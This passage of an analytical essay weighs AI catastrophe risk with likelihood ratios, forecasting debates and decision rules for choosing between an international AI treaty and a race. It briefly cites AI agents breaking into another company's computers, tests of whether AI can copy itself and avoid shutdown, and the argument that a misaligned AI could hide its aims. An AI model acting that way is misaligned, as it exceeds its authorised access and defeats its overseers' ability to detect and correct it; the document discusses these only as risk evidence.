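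The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event should change an estimate. It is the chance of seeing the event if AI is on course for catastrophe, divided by the chance of seeing it if AI is not. A starting probability of 5% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio of 2 would change the odds to 2 to 19, or a probability of 9.5%. A ratio of 5 would raise the estimate to 21%, a ratio of 1 would leave it at 5%, and a ratio of one half would lower it to 2.6%.

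People who favour a high ratio can point out that the incidents fit an old theoretical worry that capable systems will pursue a goal by means nobody approved. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics generally found such theories unpersuasive but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the best test questions the Forecasting Research Institute identified was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. An agent that breaks into another company's computers has not necessarily done either, but it is closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than a theoretical argument is.

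The ratio may be low because early agents would probably overstep their limits whether or not AI was heading for catastrophe. If the chance of such incidents was 90% when AI was heading for catastrophe and 80% when it was not, the ratio is only 1.1 and the estimate rises from 5% to 5.6%. Visible failures may also make the future safer because developers can correct them. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies could not keep learning from incidents like the one at Hugging Face. He answered that the worst failures may stay hidden, because an AI system with the wrong aims could realise this and conceal it until it no longer had to. If he is right, correcting the visible failures would give developers little assurance about the hidden ones.

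Three independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a 5% estimate to about 30%, but three that resulted from the same weakness in testing would raise it much less. The number of reported incidents also depends on how many agents people use and how willing companies are to admit failures.

Whether the ratio is 1 or 2 could decide whether a treaty is worth signing. An agreement that halves the risk removes 2.5 percentage points if the risk is 5% (a ratio of 1) and about 4.8 if it is 9.5% (a ratio of 2). Only the second reduction exceeds the 3 units lost to delay. This comparison assumes that the incidents are evidence only about the risk of a race. If the treaty would still allow the kind of agents involved, the incidents would also raise the estimated risk under a kept agreement, and the benefit of signing would grow by less.

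### Whether policy should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers use past cases, but there are none of extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the danger from large asteroids using the physics of impacts and the frequency of small ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI development. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from the tournament's written explanations that its forecasters had no special knowledge to base theirs on.

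A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is identical except that she never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better, so nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. The same rule sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens, which encourages high estimates. People who think AI could transform the world are also more likely to become AI researchers.

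Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters if they had to trust someone, because earlier research found that superforecasters outperform subject experts. The tournament's later results weaken the case for this choice, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI. But the finding that short-run accuracy does not predict long-term views supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point about track records.

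Their objection is partly moral. A democratic government that restricts what citizens may do owes them an explanation, and a panel's median estimate of 3% is a weak one. They therefore want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the danger.

Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that assigning probabilities to unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman adds that people can use numerical forecasts to check who has been right about AI progress, and that these forecasts can complement scenarios and other methods without replacing them. These are good reasons to record forecasts, but accuracy in predicting AI progress has so far revealed little about whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

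A reader of the original essay raised the more damaging objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI would increase it. The reader also argued that a policy that works when the risk is negligible should also work when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Hansson's presumption that nobody may expose others to risk without justification would put the burden on the developers instead.

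Whichever course a government chooses, it also implicitly judges the probabilities. Suppose the chance of a decisive violation is 30%, a kept agreement removes three quarters of the risk of catastrophe, and the other inputs come from the low-danger world, where the leader has a 5% chance of losing the race. The agreement then has the lower expected loss only if a race carries more than about a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the leader instead has a 30% chance of losing, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. The panel's 10% estimate for rapid progress lies between these thresholds, so if that were the risk of a race, the leader's decision would depend on its chance of losing, which the panel's question about catastrophe did not cover.

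## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

Two advisers might accept every formula used so far and still disagree about which of the two invented worlds they live in. One might put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 20% and the other at 2%, and no experiment can settle the question in time. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define this situation as deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Catastrophic AI risk fits this definition. Jackson and colleagues note that experts dispute both how a disaster would unfold and the numbers for each step. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under deep uncertainty.

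### Three rules for two worlds

The table shows the expected losses in both worlds when the chance of a decisive violation, v, is 30%. Regret is how much more an option loses than the better option in the same world.

| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of the race | 27.2 | 3.5 |
| Expected loss of the agreement | 18.3 | 11.0 |
| Regret after choosing the race | 8.9 | 0 |
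| Regret after choosing the agreement | 0 | 7.5 |

The most familiar rule is to give each world a probability and compare average losses. The agreement has the lower average loss if the high-danger world is at least 46% likely when v is 30%, or at least 14% likely when v is 10%. Two advisers who put that likelihood at 20% and 40% would therefore both reject the agreement if v is 30% and both accept it if v is 10%, so they could give the same advice without settling their dispute.

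A government with no basis for choosing the odds might treat the two worlds as equally likely. The agreement then has an average loss of 14.6 and the race 15.3. But this result depends on how one divides the possibilities. If an analyst split the low-danger world in two, according to whether AI progress stalls or continues safely, and gave all three cases equal odds, the high-danger world would have a probability of 33% and the race would have the lower average loss.

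The worst-case rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, does not require probabilities. It compares the largest expected loss under each option, here 18.3 for the agreement and 27.2 for the race, and so favours the agreement. But it ignores all other outcomes. It would still favour an agreement with an expected loss of 27 in both worlds, even though, compared with the race, that agreement would reduce the loss by 0.2 units if AI were dangerous and increase it by 23.5 if it were not.

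Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed in 1951 that people should minimise their greatest possible regret. The agreement's greatest regret is 7.5 and the race's is 8.9, so this rule also narrowly favours the agreement. The rule takes account of what a government would give up by being too cautious, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a crash programme would remove all risk of rival dominance in the low-danger world, for an expected loss of 2, but would have an expected loss of 50 in the high-danger world. The rule rejects the programme, but the agreement's greatest regret rises to 9.0 because the programme would do so much better in the low-danger world. The race's greatest regret stays at 8.9, so the rule now favours the race.

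These results leave out the possibility that the agreement openly collapses. If every breach that inspectors catch ends the agreement, as in the earlier example where they catch three attempts in four, the agreement's expected loss is 26.6 in the high-danger world and 12.1 in the low-danger one. The worst-case rule still narrowly favours the agreement, but the regret rule favours the race, and averaging favours the agreement only if the high-danger world is at least 93% likely. Whether the agreement can be repaired after a breach matters more here than which rule is used.

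### Ranges of probability

An adviser who cannot defend a single probability may be able to defend a range. For this case, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule in 1989 that compares options by their expected losses, each taken at the probability in the range that is worst for that option. If the high-danger world has a 20% to 60% chance, both options do worst at 60%, where the agreement's expected loss is 15.4 and the race's is 17.7, so the agreement is better under this rule. If the range is 10% to 40%, both do worst at 40%, where the agreement's expected loss is 13.9 and the race's is 13.0, so the race is better.

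Only the top of the range affects this choice, because both options lose more in the high-danger world. The rule therefore gives the same result for a range of 0% to 50% as for one of 45% to 50%, although someone with the first range has much more reason to doubt the danger. The choice also depends on which quantities get a range. If the chance of high danger runs up to 60% and v might be as high as 50%, the agreement's worst expected loss rises to 21.5, and the rule selects the race. The switch from the agreement to the race happens once the top of the range for v passes 38%.

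Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate instead. The analyst sets the largest loss the government could accept, then works out how wrong the estimate could be before each option's loss exceeded that limit. Suppose the best estimates are a 50% chance of high danger and a v of 30%, and both could be wrong by the same number of percentage points.

| Largest acceptable expected loss | Error the race can tolerate | Error the agreement can tolerate |
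|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 19.7 points | 14.1 points |

The agreement tolerates more error under the stricter limit because it starts from a lower expected loss, while the race tolerates more under the looser limit because errors about cheating don't affect it. A government would have to justify both its limit and the assumption that a ten-point error about the danger is as plausible as a ten-point error about cheating. Info-gap analysis also provides little information about what happens far from the best estimate, which is a serious weakness if that estimate is a guess.

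### Testing the options in many futures

Robust decision making compares options across many possible futures to find the conditions in which each fails. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes it as a way to find robust strategies, identify their vulnerabilities and evaluate the trade-offs among them. RAND uses it to advise on water supplies, energy and coastal protection. For example, a city planning a reservoir could test each design against many combinations of rainfall and population growth, then improve the design that fails in the fewest plausible combinations.

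The next table applies the same exercise, on a small scale, to the decision tree. It covers 18 futures, which combine three levels of danger, three values of v and two values for the leader's chance of losing the race (5% and 30%). In all of them, an agreement that is kept removes three quarters of the danger, and the other inputs are as before. Each cell shows when the agreement has the lower expected loss.

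| | 2% catastrophe risk in a race | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 10% | If the leader has a 30% chance of losing | In both cases | In both cases |
| v = 30% | In neither case | If the leader has a 30% chance of losing | In both cases |
| v = 50% | In neither case | In neither case | If the leader has a 30% chance of losing |

The agreement does better than the race in nine of the 18 futures. At a v of 10%, it does worse only when AI is fairly safe and the leader is almost certain to win. At 50%, it does better only when AI is very dangerous and the leader might well lose. The level of danger affects the result just as much as v does, but governments can lower v by building better inspections, while they can do little about how hard superintelligence is to control.

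No published study appears to have applied exploratory modelling to the choice between a treaty and a race. A LessWrong post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, notes that forecasts of AI timelines and catastrophes have multiplied, but its author had not yet seen any exploratory computational modelling. The closest application is in emergency planning, where *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asks what governments would need to be able to do in many different AI crises. As a warning, it cites Britain, where influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020 but preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

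Their scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. To avoid choosing only the most familiar stories, they varied three features within each class, such as whether somebody intended the harm and whether a person had to approve the crucial action. They then assessed whether each government capability would help in a scenario, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. Finally, they ranked the capabilities under five rules. Under one, they counted only capabilities that would help without backfiring, and under another, they considered only the worst scenarios.

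Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came near the top under every rule except the one that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions succeeded in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system succeeded in 32%, the highest share. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities assessed had no substitute, so a government missing any one of them might fail. All but one of the 13 would need advance preparation.

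These findings are provisional because the researchers assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, assigned the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice. But the pilot illustrates how people who disagree about the odds might agree on a first step. Governments could prepare to contain a dangerous AI system whether they intended to sign a treaty or to race.

### The value of finding out

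If a government could learn which world it was in before choosing, it would sign in the high-danger world and race in the low-danger one. At even odds, its average loss would be 10.9, compared with 14.6 if it signed without knowing. The information would therefore be worth about 3.8 units, more than the 3 units the agreement loses through delay.

Real evidence is weaker than a perfect test. A test that identified the right world 80% of the time would be worth 2.1 units, and one that was right 60% of the time would be worth 0.5. Information is also worth less to a government that is already fairly sure which world it is in. If the high-danger world were 90% likely, even a perfect test would be worth less than 0.8 units, because it would probably confirm the choice the government was about to make.

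Research on verification may be worth more than research on the size of the danger. At even odds, cutting v from 30% to 10% would lower the agreement's average loss by 5.9, from 14.6 to 8.7. A trial that only measured v, without lowering it, could also be valuable. Suppose v is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, depending on whether a new inspection method works against a determined state. Learning which is true before signing would be worth 2.6 units, because the government could race if the method failed.

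Better evidence about safety research could also reduce the losses from a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, confirming that such research is as productive as the scenario assumes would cut the lost value of AI services from 13% to about 4%.

### Waiting while the chance of an agreement falls

The value of information is a reason to wait, but an agreement available today may not be available later. A rival might pull ahead, a new leader might reject talks, or more efficient algorithms might make hidden projects harder to find. The following table shows how high the chance of losing the opportunity can be before signing immediately becomes better than waiting for a test. It assumes that the two worlds are equally likely and that waiting itself does no harm.

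| Accuracy of the coming evidence | Highest acceptable chance of losing the agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 84% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% |

A government expecting decisive evidence soon should usually wait for it. Even weak evidence justifies some risk, because at even odds the race's average loss is only 0.7 units higher than the agreement's. But these figures are too favourable to waiting. If the delay added only 2 units to the loss in the high-danger world, the middle figure would fall from 75% to 40%. The delay could plausibly raise v from 30% to 40% instead, because the response window shrinks as computing power grows. The benefit of waiting for the 80% test would then drop from 2.1 units to 0.5, even if the agreement was certain to remain available.

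The chance of an agreement could also rise. A serious accident might persuade both governments that the danger is real, but a government that waits for one is relying on the first accident being small enough to survive. Better inspection equipment might also make a deal easier to accept.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish what people learn by using a technology more widely from what they learn as time passes. In hindsight, they consider the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught researchers a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Their distinction is still a reason to avoid a very strict treaty, which would stop some of the learning that might show it was unnecessary. But learning through wider use is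 also risky, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it.

### Agreements that governments can revise

The comparison so far has treated both the agreement and the race as permanent. A government could instead sign a short agreement with a review date before it knows whether an agreement or a race is riskier. Suppose the relevant period is ten years, losses accumulate evenly, and evidence after two years shows which of the disputed scenarios is correct.

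| Course | High danger | Low danger | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for ten years | 27.2 | 3.5 | 15.3 |
| Agreement for ten years | 18.3 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Agreement for two years, then choose | 18.3 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Race for two years, then choose | 20.0 | 3.5 | 11.8 |

Both flexible courses do much better than either permanent one. The greatest regret, measured against the best course in each world, falls to 1.5 for the short agreement and 1.8 for the delayed one. Averaging, minimising the greatest regret and the worst-case rule all favour the short agreement, so it matters much less which rule is used.

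The small difference between the two flexible courses depends on how easily a government could switch. A 25% chance that no agreement would be available after two years of racing would raise the average loss of that course from 11.8 to 12.7. A 25% chance that the government would be unable to leave the short agreement would raise its average loss from 11.6 to 12.4. The assumption that losses accumulate evenly is also doubtful. If most of the danger comes late, two years of racing would cause smaller losses than those in the table, but a secret violator would also have less time to gain a decisive advantage during a two-year agreement.

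The right to leave the agreement has to be usable in practice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, summarises a similar requirement from research on investment, which is that a sequence of decisions contains a genuine option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful decision still to make. A review date would not meet this standard if staying in had become automatic, or if the leader had dismissed its researchers and could no longer restart. The study also distinguishes a company that waits from one that pays for a small pilot. The company that waits keeps the choice open but learns nothing about its own operations.

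A pilot for an AI agreement could be a single data centre in each country where inspectors test their equipment while the host country tries to deceive them. Neither government would have to slow its AI programme. If the inspections worked, the governments could sign with a lower v. If the inspections failed, each government would have exposed one site instead of its whole industry.

Governments could also agree on a limit now but bring it into force only when a trigger occurs. A trigger that identified the right world 80% of the time would lower the average loss from 14.6 to 12.5. Waiting for the 80% test would achieve the same reduction, but with more risk of losing the agreement in the meantime. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying such triggers to observable events, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without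 help, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to abandon plans that assume slow progress.

But a trigger can create a new dispute. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. Half of AI research is hard to measure, and a government that wanted to keep racing could argue about the measurement for months. The governments would do better to choose the test and who runs it before either knew which side the result would favour. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that regulators need the resources to act early and change their rules quickly, which is harder when two rivals must approve every change.

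A recent model by Koh and Sanguanmoo examines limits that can change. In it, a company gains more or suffers less from a risky technology than society does, and may also know more about it than the regulator. The company cannot undo an expansion. The regulator caps how far the company can go in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. This rule gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows. If the company stays below the cap because it fears bad news, society would want it to do so, since society has even more reason for caution. It is also the only rule of this kind that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) similarly found that rules without such a guarantee can perform very badly when a company's private information is as unhelpful as possible.

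The result supports reviewing a treaty's limits often, but it doesn't resolve deep uncertainty about the danger. In the model, the regulator and the company start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, and the worst case covers only uncertainty about what the company learns and wants. The model also assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two competing firms would slow down without a regulator. In their model, either firm can pause or resume at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. If it is high, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but mutual racing is not.

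Suppose that two evenly matched firms each increase their profits by 20% a year when both race, that safety research moves at half their top speed, and that getting ahead of safety research brings a constant annual hazard. The firms then earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if the hazard is above 10%. If safety research moved at 80% of their top speed, the threshold would be 4%, because keeping pace would mean giving up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But restraint is harder to sustain when each side can hide its latest systems for a time, so even a voluntary and reversible pause would benefit from inspections. Their model assumes that everyone knows how far safety research has come, which is one of the main things people dispute.

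An agreement should also specify in advance whether to relax the deadline or the risk limit if safety research is less productive than expected. Slow research will increase the risk if governments have fixed the dates when development may resume, and will delay those dates if they have fixed the acceptable risk instead. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, no rule can guarantee both the risk ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay if safety research might be less than 57% as productive as assumed. The paper's policy can guarantee both only if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Negotiators would therefore need evidence that nobody has about research productivity before they could promise both a safe result and a quick return to full-speed development.

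### Hidden probabilities

Critics object that rules of this kind only appear to avoid probabilities, and for the two worlds they are right. With two options and two worlds, minimising the greatest regret always gives the same answer as averaging the outcomes as if each world were equally likely, so an official who follows this rule while refusing to estimate the chance of high danger is acting as though it were 50%. The worst-case rule gives the same answer as treating the high-danger world as certain, because both options do worst there.

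The result also depends on the choice of worlds. If the high-danger world had a 15% rather than a 20% risk of catastrophe in a race or after a violation, with the other inputs unchanged, the race's greatest regret would fall from 8.9 to 5.5, and the regret rule would favour the race. The evidence for either risk estimate is too weak to rule out the other.

Testing many futures reduces this problem without removing it. The agreement succeeds in 9 of the table's 18 futures, but adding a column for a 1% risk of catastrophe would lower its share to 10 of 24. Mengesha and colleagues accept this criticism of their own method, noting that if nobody assigns weights to the scenarios, the selection of scenarios acts as the weighting. In an American exercise they describe, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism.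 Their own scenarios fit a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

An analyst can answer part of the objection by reporting the conditions under which the agreement does worse than a race, instead of the totals. For example, the agreement does worse when v is 50% and a race carries a 10% risk, however many other futures are in the table. Readers can then apply their own probabilities. The analyst still has to decide which conditions to test, so advocates and critics of the agreement should each be able to add futures before anyone sees the results.

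### Precaution on both sides

Precaution raises a similar problem because each option has its own worst case. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* invokes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which the worst outcomes of AI development would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the danger. An opponent of the treaty can apply the same reasoning to the risk that a rival cheats and gains permanent dominance. In the high-danger world, the agreement's expected loss is 42.2 if a decisive violation is certain, compared with 27.2 for the race. A government following the worst-case rule would therefore choose the race if it considers any v above 56% possible, and the agreement otherwise.

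*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the possibility that a regulator will greatly overestimate the probability or severity of a catastrophe and needlessly delay a useful technology. A government that signed because it overestimated the danger would lose 7.5 units in the low-danger world, while one that underestimated the danger and raced would lose 8.9 in the high-danger world. With these inputs the two losses are almost equal, so caution alone doesn't favor either course.

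Some legal versions of precaution seem to avoid this symmetry by ranking the interests at stake. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a European court ruling that public health, safety and the environment take precedence over economic interests. If a government treated the loss from delay as economic and ignored it, the agreement's expected loss in the low-danger world would fall from 11.0 to 8.0, still more than twice the race's 3.5. Most of the remaining 8.0 comes from the danger that a rival will dominate, which a government would also describe as a matter of safety. Sunstein's principle also requires reducing the risk by the methods that cost least. A two-year agreement meets this requirement better than a ten-year one because it gives the same protection in the high-danger world and loses 6 units less in the low-danger world.
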